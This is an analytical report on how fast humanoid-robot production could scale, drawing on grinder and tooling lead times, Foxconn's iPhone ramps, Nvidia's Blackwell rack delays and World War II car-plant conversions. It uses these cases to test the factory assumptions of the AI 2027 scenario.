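Wuzhou budgets about 585,000 yuan per grinder, or a little over $80,000, so 77,000 grinders would cost around 45 billion yuan. Chinese makers of machine tools and related products took in more than ten times as much, 531 billion yuan, in the first half of 2026, according to CFi. The industry is big enough to build the grinders eventually, but only a small part of it makes precision grinders now, and that part would probably have to grow many times over.

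Wuzhou allows 36 months to build the factory on a new site and doesn't expect full output until the sixth year. It allows 30 months for a smaller project in one of its existing buildings. The company has few robot orders so far and isn't in a hurry, so these schedules are weak evidence of how fast it could expand if customers urgently needed screws.

### From frozen design to first robot

Suppose a company freezes the design of its robot on 4 January 2027. The robot has stamped brackets, moulded covers, cast housings and ground gears and screws. The company orders everything that day, and its building is ready. The times below are assumptions, chosen to be fairly quick.

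| Task | Can start after | Weeks | Ends in week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make moulds | Design freeze | 14 | 14 |
| Make die-casting dies | Design freeze | 18 | 18 |
| Make stamping dies | Design freeze | 20 | 20 |
| Build and deliver grinders | Design freeze | 30 | 30 |
| Install grinders and make good gears and screws | Delivery of grinders | 8 | 38 |
| Build assembly cells | Design freeze | 26 | 26 |
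| Test cells at the supplier | End of cell building, arrival of castings | 4 | 30 |
| Ship and commission cells | Supplier's test | 6 | 36 |
| Run the line pilot | All of the above | 8 | 46 |

The grinders determine when the first saleable robot comes off the line, which is 22 November 2027. They take 30 weeks to arrive and eight to set up, and the line pilot takes another eight. The stamping dies could be 18 weeks late without changing that date.

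Suppose that in week 16 a housing cracks in a test and engineers have to redesign it. The new die takes another 18 weeks and arrives in week 34. The supplier's test of the assembly cells, which needs the castings, can't start until then. The test ends in week 38, the cells are running by week 44, and the pilot ends in week 52. The first robot is finished on 3 January 2028. The castings are 16 weeks late, but the robot is only six weeks late because the original plan had ten weeks to spare for the castings. If engineers had redesigned a plastic cover in week 16 instead, the new mould would have arrived in week 30 without delaying the robot.

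Paying to speed up only the slowest item would save little time. If the company found all its grinders in stock, it would save only two weeks, because it would then be waiting for the assembly cells. If the cells were as hard to build as Tesla's module line and took 18 months in all, the first robot would take almost 20 months. Even the 46-week plan is more than twice as long as the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* allows.

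### Could soft tooling and 3D printing remove the wait?

A company in a hurry could avoid production dies at first by using soft tooling (cheap tools with a short life), 3D-printing its tools, or milling parts directly from solid metal. Stratasys, which makes 3D printers, says in *FDM tooling sheet metal forming* that some printed forming tools take less than 24 hours to make and cost 50 to 70 percent less than machined ones. In tests they lasted hundreds of cycles. These tools are for slower forming methods, such as pressing the sheet with a rubber pad, and Stratasys concedes that metal tools are still better for very tight tolerances, heavy wear and years of use.

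Whether this makes sense depends on the number of parts. Ignoring materials, the cost per part is roughly

*c* = *T*/*L* + *rt*

where *T* is the price of the tool, *L* is the number of parts it makes before it wears out, *r* is the hourly cost of the machine and its operator, and *t* is the time per part in hours. The table assumes $60 an hour. The bracket's steel die costs $80,000, the top of Abis Mould's range for a standard progressive die, and lasts 500,000 strokes. The printed tool costs $1,000 and lasts 1,000 parts, which is generous. The other figures are also assumptions.

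| Part and method | Tool cost per part | Time per part | Total per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket, steel die | $0.16 | 3 seconds | $0.21 |
| Bracket, printed tool | $1.00 | 2 minutes | $3.00 |
| Housing, die-cast and then machined | $1.00 | 6 minutes | $7.00 |
| Housing, milled from solid | None | 30 minutes | $30.00 |

The soft-tooled bracket costs 14 times as much, but using four of them adds only about $11 per robot, which is little for an expensive machine. Milling 25 housings from solid adds $575, which a company expecting huge profits would willingly pay to start earlier.

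Machine time is a bigger problem. At 10,000 robots a month, the plant needs 250,000 housings, and milling them from solid takes 125,000 machine-hours. If each machine runs for 600 hours a month, that is 208 milling machines. If the housings are cast first, with one minute of casting and five of finishing for each, the plant needs about 35 milling machines and seven casting machines. Milling from solid would avoid the wait for a die, but the company would have to find over 170 more milling machines in a record year for machine-tool orders. At 100 robots a month, two or three machines would be enough to mill the housings from solid.

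Companies therefore tend to start with soft tools and switch to hard ones as volume grows. SAE's *Tooling decisions play major role in cost turnaround time* (2018) quotes the head of a metal-parts company saying that more efficient tooling can pay for itself within weeks or a few months.

In the 46-week example, soft tooling wouldn't get the first robot built any sooner, since the dies and moulds arrive well before the grinders are ready. It would help after the late design change, because the company could mill some of the redesigned housings within a few weeks and use them to test the assembly cells on time. The new casting die would still arrive in week 34, before the line pilot, and the first robot would be back on schedule for 22 November. The gears and screws would still have to wait for the grinders, because they are made without dies.

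## How does Foxconn start a new iPhone every year?

Foxconn, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that assembles most iPhones, takes a new model from the start of mass production to hundreds of thousands of phones a day in one to two months. Ford took about seven months to bring its aluminium truck to full production, and Tesla took nearly twelve to reach an output of 5,000 Model 3s in a week. Foxconn is faster because Apple and its suppliers have already spent a year or more testing the phone and the process for making it, and because each phone closely resembles the last. A robot maker could copy the method and might hire the same workers, but its first product would have no earlier model to build on.

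### The builds before the line starts

A new phone begins as prototypes. Some only look like the finished product and others only work like it, and the working ones are often too big for the case, according to Embedded Artistry's *Proto Stage*, a guide for hardware engineers. Three validation builds follow, roughly equivalent to a car maker's tool trial and line pilot.

| Build | What engineers want to know |
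|---|---|
| Engineering validation (EVT) | Can a factory make the phone in its intended form, and where are the bottlenecks? |
| Design validation (DVT) | Do phones from near-final tools survive drops, heat, water and wear? |
| Production validation (PVT) | Do the real line and its quality checks work at speed? |

Apple takes its phones through these stages in this order, according to 9to5Mac's *iPhone 17 production on track for expected September launch*. Hardware companies usually lock the design by the end of the second build. In the last build, Foxconn sends a small number of phones down the line to look for problems. The iPhone 6 was reportedly still at this stage on 13 August 2014, five weeks before it went on sale (iClarified, *iPhone 6 Enters Final Quality Control Phase as Mass Production Nears*, 2014).

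Finding the faults is slow, manual work. Cult of Mac describes engineers flying to the factories and watching the lines for hours, days or weeks, with hundreds or even thousands of problems to fix over a product's development. According to AppleInsider, each round of prototypes takes about two months and a phone may need three. Apple then repeats the engineering build until the phone passes. Apple therefore probably has to start work on a phone before the previous year's model goes on sale.

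### A summer in Zhengzhou

Foxconn's largest iPhone plant is in Zhengzhou, in central China. It employed about 200,000 people in 2022, according to MacRumors' *Apple Supplier Foxconn Offering Big Bonuses to Alleviate Worker Shortages* (2022).

By 23 July 2026, Apple's suppliers had started mass production of the iPhone 18 range and were raising output earlier than usual (Chen, 2026, *Apple reportedly ramps up iPhone 18 production as Foxconn hiring surges*). Foxconn then increased its pay offers to attract more workers. The pay figures below come from *Foxconn launches urgent multi-city recruitment drive in China* (Global Times, 2026) and the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). The dates for the Duo, Apple's first folding phone, come from *Apple's iPhone Duo exclusively assembled in C. China's Henan* (Zhang, 2026).

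| 2026 | Production | Pay on offer at Zhengzhou |
|---|---|---|
| July | Mass production of the iPhone 18 range begins | 6,000-yuan bonus, or 26 yuan an hour for temporary workers |
| August | Urgent hiring from the middle of the month | 7,800 to 8,200 yuan, or 28 yuan an hour |
| 9 September | Apple presents the Duo | – |
| 11 October | Foxconn still scaling up the Duo | – |
| 23 October | Duo goes on sale | – |
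| Late November | Temporary hiring has ended | 14 yuan an hour for permanent staff |

The August hourly rate is a little over $4. Workers get the bonus only if they stay three months, so someone who starts in mid-August must stay until mid-November to get it, shortly before hiring of temporary workers stops. Yicai (2026) reported in August that some Foxconn plants expected to stay busy until the end of the year.

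In 2024, Foxconn hired 50,000 extra workers at its Zhengzhou plant in two weeks, or about 3,600 a day, according to MacRumors' *Foxconn Hires 50,000 More Workers as Apple Boosts iPhone 16 Production* (2024). Apple usually starts selling new iPhones less than two weeks after presenting them, so the plant has to reach peak output in late August, as AppleInsider explained in 2025.

At its peak, the Zhengzhou factory makes about 500,000 phones a day. Fortune (2013) gave this figure for the iPhone 5S, when the factory was running around the clock, and Fortune (2023) gave about the same one. The later figure may just repeat the earlier one, but both are consistent with AppleInsider's "hundreds of thousands" for a fully staffed plant in 2025.

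If 200,000 people work ten hours a day to make 500,000 phones, each phone takes about four hours of labour. This estimate is very rough because some of those people make parts or run the canteens. Workers on the iPhone 17 earned $1.70 to $3.52 an hour, according to China Labor Watch's *Apple's Dependence on China In Its Supply Chain* (2026). Even at the top rate, labour costs about $14 a phone, so Foxconn has little reason to automate a job that will change next summer.

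### Why the ramp is so short

Most changes from one year's iPhone to the next are small. People still do most of the assembly, and a new worker can learn one short task quickly, so Foxconn can raise output by adding people and copying stations. Tesla couldn't raise output this way on its battery-module line.

Some of the work at Zhengzhou is automated. Reporters who visited in October 2026 saw robot arms, automated carts and an AI system that checks for microscopic flaws in seconds, according to People's Daily Online (2026). Foxconn has begun to use AI in moulding, milling, circuit-board assembly and production scheduling too (Tu, 2026, *Foxconn expands AI deployment with smart manufacturing across sites worldwide*). Carrying parts and inspecting surfaces are easier to automate than fitting parts together, because those tasks change less from year to year.

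Foxconn also has an advantage in making metal frames because it already has large numbers of general-purpose milling machines to cut them, whereas a new robot maker would have to find its own.

The Zhengzhou complex also has its own lines for camera modules and anodised frames, as Zhang reports, so an engineer who finds a badly fitting camera may only have to walk to another building. Apple buys many components itself and sells them to the companies that assemble its products, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025). It can reserve scarce parts long before Foxconn needs them.

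Apple pays for much of the equipment too. In its annual reports, it used to forecast its combined spending on "product tooling and manufacturing process equipment" and corporate facilities. The forecast was $7.1 billion for fiscal 2012 (Fortune, 2011) and $9.15 billion for fiscal 2013 (Fortune, 2012). Including its shops, Apple expected to spend $10 billion in fiscal 2013 but spent only $7 billion, according to *Apple’s CapEx* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013).

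The 2025 report has no separate line for tooling in its breakdown of property and equipment. Apple paid $12.7 billion for property, plant and equipment that year, a figure that also covers offices, shops and data centres. It also recorded $16.1 billion of variable lease costs, which depend mainly on how much of the leased assets' output Apple buys. These costs probably cover a lot of equipment that suppliers own but use for Apple. The two figures add up to $28.8 billion, a generous upper limit on what Apple spent on tooling and production equipment.

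Apple also owns machinery, equipment and software that originally cost $83.4 billion, compared with $68 billion for GM's special tools and machinery. Some of Apple's total is computers and software, but Foxconn's quick production ramp depends on a very large investment that Apple has already made.

### When the product or the place is new

Apple has needed more time when it changed the phone's form. The iPhone X, the first iPhone with a screen covering almost the whole front, went on sale in November 2017, six weeks after the more conventional iPhone 8.

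The Duo was a bigger change, with a hinge and a folding screen. According to AppleInsider, its first round of prototypes began in June 2025, 16 months before it went on sale. Foxconn put up two buildings in 2026, at least partly for the Duo, with about 100,000 square metres of floor space. It also worked with Apple on special 3D-printing equipment for the hinge area. The phone reached shops 44 days after Apple presented it, about a month later than usual. Some buyers found faults in the inner screen, and Apple reportedly ran short of replacements.

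Foxconn moved workers quickly when demand for the Duo turned out to be weaker than expected. By early December, about six weeks after the Duo went on sale, workers told reporters that the company had moved some Duo staff to the iPhone 18 Pro and split up some folding-phone lines, Ifeng reports. A car maker with a dedicated body shop would have found this much harder.

The same dependence on people caused trouble in 2022. Covid outbreaks disrupted the Zhengzhou plant, and workers locked in under Covid rules clashed with security forces on 22 November. Apple announced that output was well below its expectations. Foxconn quadrupled the daily bonus to 400 yuan to keep its workers. It still had the tools, suppliers and knowledge to make the phone, but it couldn't keep enough people on the line.

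Apple then planned to make the iPhone 15 in India, Fortune (2023) reported. Moving an established design to India has proved easier than starting a new one there. Apple has always built new designs in China first, according to Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, quoted in a later Fortune article. Gurman doubted that Apple could make its complex twentieth-anniversary phones anywhere else by 2027. Nearly four years after the Zhengzhou disruption, Foxconn's Chinese factories were still assembling every Duo. Apple can afford Indian factories, so the delay probably has more to do with the experience of engineers and suppliers than with buildings.

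### Could Zhengzhou build robots?

If labour were the only limit, a plant like Zhengzhou could build about a million humanoids a month, the rate *AI 2027* expects from the whole world in 2028. This assumes each robot takes 50 hours to assemble, about what the earlier learning-curve example reached after 10,000 robots. The plant's 200,000 people work two million hours a day, enough for 40,000 robots. At the top iPhone wage, assembly labour would cost $176 a robot, so a company in a hurry could start by assembling robots by hand and automate later.

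But at that rate, the plant would use up the world's annual output of reducers in less than two weeks.

It would also need much more space, because a robot is hundreds of times heavier than a phone and has to stand up and walk during its tests. Denain and Rivière estimate output at 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year. At that rate, the two new buildings at Zhengzhou could make about 97,000 a year, and making a million a month would take about 124 times as much floor space. Their estimate comes from a young factory, and a more experienced maker could probably build several times as many in the same space, but enough space might still be harder to find than enough workers.

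Durability tests would be harder to speed up. Someone who opens a folding phone 100 times a day for five years folds it about 180,000 times. A machine that folds it once a second can do the same in two days, so engineers can try a new hinge several times in a month.

A robot's elbow might bend every two seconds for 16 hours a day, or 53 million times over five years. Testing a joint through that many bends at one a second would take 20 months. Engineers could run hundreds of joints side by side, which would reveal early failures and show how much the joints vary, but it wouldn't make any one joint wear out sooner. They could also raise the speed or the load to shorten the test, though a gearbox that overheats as a result may fail in a way it never would in use. More likely, a company in a hurry would sell its robots before the test ended and replace worn joints later. It would need a large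 stock of spare joints when joints were scarcest.

Electronics makers would have the clearest advantage with a robot's circuit boards, cameras and hands. Workers could assemble a hand at a bench, much like a phone. Experience with phones would help less with the hips and knees, which carry heavy loads.

### The humanoid work so far

Contract electronics makers have started to work with humanoid companies, but on a small scale. In February 2025 the Texas start-up Apptronik announced that Jabil, an American contract manufacturer, would build its Apollo humanoid, but did not say how many. In July 2026 Foxconn took a $9 million stake in a listed shell company linked to Agility Robotics (Tu, 2026, *Foxconn deepens humanoid robotics bet with US$9 million stake in Agility-linked SPAC*). Agility had just announced plans to go public and has several ties to Taiwanese suppliers (Tu, 2026, *Agility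 Robotics IPO strengthens Foxconn's long-term robotics ambitions*). It probably still makes only a few hundred robots a year.

Foxconn doesn't seem to be betting mainly on humanoids. Liao (2026) reports in *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype* that the company gave robots less attention at its 2026 technology show than the year before and concentrated on industrial and medical machines.

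The small market probably explains much of this caution. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's humanoid shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Foxconn's Zhengzhou plant, at its peak, makes 50,000 phones in two and a half hours. Li (2026) argues in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that Chinese companies may already be making more humanoids than customers have a proven use for. Foxconn also has better-established work, especially AI servers, and Apple now provides less than 29 percent of its revenue, down from more than half (Lovejoy, 2026, *Foxconn used to make half its revenue from Apple*). A firm order for a million robots would change Foxconn's priorities, but the company would still have to wait for the robots' joints.

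## What slowed the first Nvidia Blackwell server racks?

A chip fault and then a series of faults in the finished racks delayed the first Blackwell racks from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia announced the rack in March 2024, but its suppliers didn't reach about 1,000 racks a week until around May 2025. They then switched to an improved model within weeks. Demand and money were close to unlimited throughout, as the AI scenarios assume they will be for robots, so the case gives some idea of which delays would remain in robot manufacturing.

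### From eight chips to 72

The rack, called the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations) and 36 ordinary processors, according to Data Center Dynamics. Nvidia says fast links let the GPUs act as a single, massive GPU. Earlier AI servers typically held eight GPUs in an air-cooled box, which the manufacturer could test on its own before the customer slid it into a rack. The NVL72 is built and tested as a complete rack, with its cables, power supplies and cooling pipes.

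The Blackwell rack uses about 125 kilowatts, while most data centres allow 12 to 20 kilowatts a rack, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Fans can't remove that much heat from such a small space, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips.

According to Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*, TSMC makes the Blackwell chips and packages them with memory, a Foxconn subsidiary is among the largest makers of the modules that hold them, and Foxconn and Quanta are the main builders of complete racks. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, told investors in February 2025 that 350 plants made Blackwell's 1.5 million components, AlphaStreet reports. An analyst on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) put the time from starting a silicon wafer to finishing a rack at 12 months.

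Testing a whole rack takes a lot of equipment. Technicians typically check the pipes for leaks, fill them with coolant, switch on the electronics and run heavy calculations on all 72 GPUs at once. Each test bay therefore needs about as much power and cooling as the rack will need in the customer's data centre. If suppliers make 1,000 racks a week and test each for two days, about 290 racks are being tested at any moment, using 36 megawatts. Testing each for a week would catch more faults but require 1,000 bays and 125 megawatts.

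Faults also cause more delay in a larger product. Suppose one GPU in a hundred, counting its connections and cooling, has a fault that earlier tests missed. About 8 percent of eight-GPU servers would then fail their final test, compared with 52 percent of 72-GPU racks, and each fault in a rack would hold up all 72 GPUs until someone found it.

### The chip fault

In May 2024, Huang said Blackwell would start shipping in Nvidia's second quarter, which ended in July, according to Quartz. By early August, there were reports of a delay of three months or more (CRN, *Nvidia*). Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had sent samples to customers but had changed the chip's mask "to improve production yield" (The Next Platform, 2024). Nvidia now planned to start increasing production in its fourth quarter, which ran from late October to January.

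A mask is a plate with the pattern for one layer of a chip, which the factory projects onto silicon wafers. Yield is the share of chips that work. Huang said the chip needed no functional changes, so the problem was low yield. Correcting a mask means making a new plate and then running new wafers through the factory, which takes months even if engineers find the mistake quickly.

Fortune (2024) noted that the new date was still within Nvidia's earlier plan to ship in the second half of the year, though at the late end. The start of production shipments was at least three months later than Huang had stated in May.

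### The rack faults

In August 2024, SemiAnalysis reported that the racks themselves had trouble with power delivery, overheating and the supply of cooling parts. In November, The Information reported that GPUs were overheating when suppliers connected 72 of them in a rack, and that Nvidia had asked for several changes to the rack's design. The Financial Times later also reported leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*.

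Nvidia's suppliers described the situation differently. The market research firm TrendForce reported that Foxconn planned small shipments in late 2024 and a ramp-up in early 2025, and that Quanta said its schedule hadn't changed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s First Blackwell GB200 NVL72 Server Racks Shipped* reports that Dell had already started shipping racks. Zuhair reports in *Taiwanese Server Manufacturers Deny Overheating Issues with NVIDIA’s GB200 AI Servers* that Taiwanese manufacturers denied the racks overheated. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thought the overheating reports were overblown, and his firm called the changes to the cooling system minor, according to 3DTested.

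The flat denials are hard to believe, because the Financial Times later reported that Foxconn, Wistron and other suppliers had made "a series of breakthroughs" on these faults. Patel's view fits the delay better, since even a minor change to a cooling part can take weeks if every supplier has to get the new part, fit it and repeat the leak test.

Some customers didn't wait for the Blackwell racks. Microsoft had planned to install racks with at least 50,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Phoenix, but OpenAI asked Microsoft for Nvidia's older Hopper chips instead, according to TechPowerUp's summary of a report by The Information. Those 50,000 chips would fill about 700 racks, which is less than five days of production at the rate suppliers reached a few months later.

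The delay hardly shows in Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter to January 2025, up 12 percent from the previous quarter. It was still selling Hopper chips, much as Ford kept supplying dealers with steel-bodied trucks from its Kansas City plant while it rebuilt the one in Dearborn. A company converting its only plant to make its first robot would have no other product to sell during a delay.

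### A thousand racks a week

By late May 2025, the suppliers had largely fixed the racks. According to the transcript on StatementDog, Kress told investors that manufacturing yields had improved significantly and that major hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, were "each" installing nearly 1,000 racks a week. But DIGITIMES and Bisnow's *Nvidia Earnings Show Strong But Shifting Data Center Demand* both treated that figure as the hyperscalers' combined total.

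A combined total of 1,000 racks a week is much more plausible than 1,000 for each of the four companies. At an assumed price of $3 million a rack, 1,000 racks a week would bring in $39 billion a quarter, about equal to Nvidia's entire data-centre revenue of $39.1 billion for the quarter to April 2025, as given in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*. If each company had taken 1,000 a week, the racks would have brought in four times as much. In August, Nvidia also gave total production as about 1,000 racks a week.

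| Date | Event | Racks a week |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Nvidia announces the GB200 NVL72 | None |
| August 2024 | Nvidia confirms the mask change | None |
| November 2024 | First racks ship amid reports of overheating | Few |
| May 2025 | Suppliers have fixed most of the rack faults | Nearly 1,000 |
| Late July and early August 2025 | Factories switch to the GB300 | Not published |
| Late August 2025 | GB300 in full production | About 1,000 |

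Rack production took about six months to go from the first units to 1,000 a week. Ford took a similar time, seven months, to bring its aluminium truck to full production, while iPhone production ramps up much faster.

Nvidia's suppliers had advantages over a company making its first robot. They already made AI servers, and several of them were building the same rack, so a fix that worked in one factory could help the others. They also knew well in advance which parts to order.

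### A successor that kept the rack

The next model, the GB300, had faster chips in nearly the same rack. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said it would match the GB200's size and electrical and mechanical specifications, so suppliers and customers could keep using what they had built for the older model. Nvidia had planned a new circuit board called Cordelia but returned to the GB200's board design to get the racks out faster, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues*. That decision fits Terwiesch and Xu's argument for delaying changes during a production ramp.

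Factories switched to the GB300 in late July and early August 2025. On 27 August, Kress said production was "back at full speed", which suggests it had dipped during the switch, but for a few weeks at most. In the quarter to October, the GB300 provided about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, according to Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

Those few weeks cover only the changeover. Nvidia had sent GB300 samples to large customers in May, and if the 12-month figure is right, TSMC had started many of the chips in 2024. A robot maker could switch models this quickly only if it had ordered the new joints long before.

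### The 2026 generation

Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, was a test of whether the suppliers' experience would carry over to new chips. In November 2025 Kress said Nvidia had made the Vera Rubin rack easier to manufacture while keeping it compatible with the previous one. She also said Nvidia's partners had "mastered" building and installing such racks, and she expected Vera Rubin production to rise in the second half of 2026.

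Hyperscalers got Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, running in about a month, half the time they had needed for the first Blackwell racks, Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, its first on sale, Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That was almost a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. Nvidia called it the fastest ramp in its history, although it had said the same about Blackwell.

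Some of that saving probably came from the data centres, which already had liquid cooling and enough power for such racks. The switch also left the factories with a gap in revenue. In August 2026 Taiwanese suppliers were relying on older Nvidia racks and on servers for Google and Amazon to fill it until Vera Rubin reached volume production, according to Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*.

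A bigger redesign may go less smoothly. In July 2026, Kyber, a later and substantially different rack, was rumoured to have been delayed from 2027 to 2028. Tu (2026) reports in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* that Nvidia denied this. But Shilov (2026) notes in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that when Huang told reporters a week later that the company's plans were intact, he didn't address Kyber. If the rumour is true, the delay would fit the pattern at car plants, where experience helps most when the new model shares its platform with the old one.

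### How similar is a robot?

Some of a humanoid's faults will also appear only when the whole machine runs. If each of its 30 joints has a 1 percent chance of a fault that earlier tests missed, 26 percent of the robots will fail their first full test. If dexterous hands bring the total to 90 joints, 60 percent will fail. At a million robots a month, factories would have to repair 260,000 to 600,000 of them. If each robot needed an eight-hour test, the factories would also need about 11,000 test spaces running around the clock, not counting repeat tests.

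Robot makers could reduce these numbers by testing joints and hands thoroughly before assembly. A joint is probably easier to test alone than a GPU that has to exchange data with 71 others, and robot makers wouldn't have to supply 125 kilowatts to every test space. But the price of a cheap robot, unlike that of a rack that sells for millions of dollars, can't cover days of testing and repair.

The speed of the recovery is somewhat encouraging for the AI scenarios. At $3 million each, 1,000 racks a week are worth about $13 billion a month, as much as a million robots at $13,000 each. The server industry reached that level about six months after shipping its first racks. But much of a rack's price is Nvidia's profit (its gross margin was above 70 percent), so the sales figure greatly overstates the physical work involved. A million robots a month is also about 230 times as many machines as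 1,000 racks a week.

Nvidia also committed money to its suppliers far ahead of its sales. Its supply commitments rose by 63 percent in the quarter to October 2025. A robot maker that wanted to increase production as quickly would have to make similar commitments for reducers, roller screws and the machines that grind them, probably before it knew whether its robot worked.

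## How fast have car plants switched to products other than cars?

By June 1942, about five months after they stopped building cars for civilians, American car makers had two-thirds of their machine tools on war work. Converting a car-engine factory to full-rate production of aircraft engines took about 23 months, and Ford needed three years to turn open farmland into a plant producing a bomber an hour. *AI 2027* and several other forecasts use the war as a precedent for robot factories, so it matters which of these times they rely on.

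### A bomber an hour

The most famous case is Willow Run, a bomber plant near Detroit that Ford built as a new factory rather than converting a car plant. Ford broke ground on farmland in April 1941, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Video Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Ford built it to make the B-24, a four-engine bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. Parts of the plant were working by September, according to The Henry Ford's museum page *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

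Accounts differ on when Ford finished its first bomber. Business Insider says one took off on 15 May 1942, while The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* says the first came off the line within 14 months of groundbreaking. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, counts deliveries from September 1942, 17 months after groundbreaking. That is the best date for the start of production, because the earlier aircraft probably served mainly as tests.

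Ford reached its target in April 1944, when workers built 453 bombers in 468 hours, according to The Henry Ford. That total includes only working hours, with two nine-hour shifts a day, six days a week. Counting nights and Sundays, the plant finished a bomber every 95 minutes. The official history gives a lower peak of 428 bombers, in August 1944. By the museum's figures, Ford took 19 months to go from its first bomber to its target rate, slightly longer than it had taken to build the plant and deliver that first bomber.

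William Knudsen, the former GM president who ran much of the government's early production effort, thought it would take 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*.

Design changes caused much of the trouble. Ford had planned its tools around a fixed design, but the Army kept improving the aircraft. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study for an American defence think tank, counts 372 changes to the initial design, which took Ford 290,000 hours of retooling. In 1943 a change to the gun turret in the nose took another 208,000 hours. That September, the Army's procurement command was so worried about Willow Run that it suggested the government take over management of the plant.

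Ford and the Army kept the line moving without freezing the design completely. Ford built its bombers in batches, finishing one batch to the old design while it prepared the tools for the next. The Army then sent many finished aircraft to modification centres, where crews added armour, guns or radio equipment. *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history, says there were eventually 28 of these centres, with more than 45,000 workers at the peak. A robot maker could also build a standard model and refit it later, but it would need a second workforce for the refitting.

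### Five months in Detroit

Existing car plants switched to munitions much faster than Ford could build Willow Run. The government stopped production of passenger cars after 31 January 1942, and the industry had finished most of its conversion by June. Before the war, car companies had said that only 10 to 15 percent of their machine tools could make munitions, while unions and machine-tool builders said half. The actual share in June 1942 was 66 percent.

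In June 1942, a third of the auto industry's tools were still not in war work, even though the industry had almost nothing else to make. The tools that were in war work included those making trucks, which needed little conversion. Motor vehicles and their parts made up more than 70 percent of the industry's munitions output in 1940 and more than 56 percent in 1941.

Car makers had also been preparing since October 1940, when Knudsen asked them to make parts for 12,000 bombers. By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, they had $4 billion of munitions work. The switch took about 20 months from Knudsen's request. The five months are closer to a modern plant's changeover downtime, which also comes after most of the design work and tool orders.

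Converting a car plant was harder when the new product was less like a car, as with aircraft engines. Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, compared an Allison aircraft engine with a Cadillac car engine. The Allison's connecting rod needed 93 machining and other operations, versus 25 for the Cadillac's, and its cylinder block had 17 pieces instead of one. According to Wanek, Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines.

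Those tools took six to 12 months to arrive. About 200 companies, with fewer than 100 employees on average, made most of the country's machine tools in 1940. Manufacturers often ordered tools only when they were about to need them, and some companies hoarded tools they weren't using. The government eventually bought a large stock of machine tools in advance so it could send them to whichever plant needed them.

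During World War II, building a new aircraft-engine plant and getting it to full production took 23 months, and converting a car-engine factory took about as long. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* explains that the special machinery took about as long to make as a new plant took to build. A company converting an old engine plant to make robot joints might face the same delay if it had to wait for grinders.

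### How much came from converted lines?

During the Second World War, converted lines made most of the products that resembled cars, and new plants made much of the rest. No single figure covers the whole war, but Wanek reports that in October 1941 car companies planned to do 62 percent of their defence work in new government-funded plants and 38 percent in converted ones. The converted share may have risen after civilian car production ended, although the government also paid for many more new plants in 1942.

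Car makers built most of their military trucks and jeeps in converted plants. They made 2.6 million trucks and more than 600,000 jeeps during the war, according to San Jose State University. Building tanks required stronger floors, different layouts and many more machine tools. Car companies ran the plants that built about 47,000 of America's 88,410 tanks, but three-quarters of those 47,000 (35,371) came from two new government-funded plants. Converted car plants made parts for the new plants to assemble.

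In aviation, most of the increase in output came from plants and extensions built after 1939. Car companies made well over half of the aircraft engines, but mostly in new plants. The government paid 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Of the money the Army Air Forces oversaw, 61 percent went to machinery and equipment and 35 percent to buildings.

Having enough factories didn't guarantee enough output. By 1943 the country had more aircraft plants and machine tools than it could use, yet deliveries were usually behind schedule. The official history attributes the delays to poor management and shortages of materials and labour, among other difficulties. Wanek reports that a shortage of steel tracks delayed more than 10,000 tanks in November 1942. A shortage of frames similarly held back Ford's aluminium trucks in 2015.

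### What would five times faster mean?

The dates in *AI 2027* imply that a wartime conversion took 20 to 30 months, which fits the official averages well. The scenario then assumes conversions about five times as fast.

| Wartime job | Average time | One-fifth of that |
|---|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant, to first acceptable aircraft | 18 months | 3.6 months |
| New aircraft assembly plant, to full production | 31 months | 6.2 months |
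| Working aircraft plant switched to another type | 28 months | 5.6 months |
| Working aircraft plant expanded | 21 months | 4.2 months |
| Car-engine factory converted to aircraft engines | About 23 months | About 4.6 months |

The scenario's starting point is therefore reasonable, but its factor of five is doubtful. These averages also somewhat favor the scenario, because the times for new plants start with construction and leave out earlier planning. The factories were also mostly making aircraft and engines from existing designs, whereas OpenBrain would still be designing its robots and buying its factories in early 2028.

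Production growth is another test of the claim. Denain and Rivière compared annual output multipliers before and after a sudden rise in demand. A multiplier of 2.8 means a year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's.

The table below applies their wartime multipliers to robots. It starts from 200,000 robots a year, their assumption for humanoids at the end of 2027, and shows how long output would take to grow 60-fold, to a million a month. If output multiplies by *m* each year, the growth takes ln 60 / ln *m* years. The last column divides that time by five.

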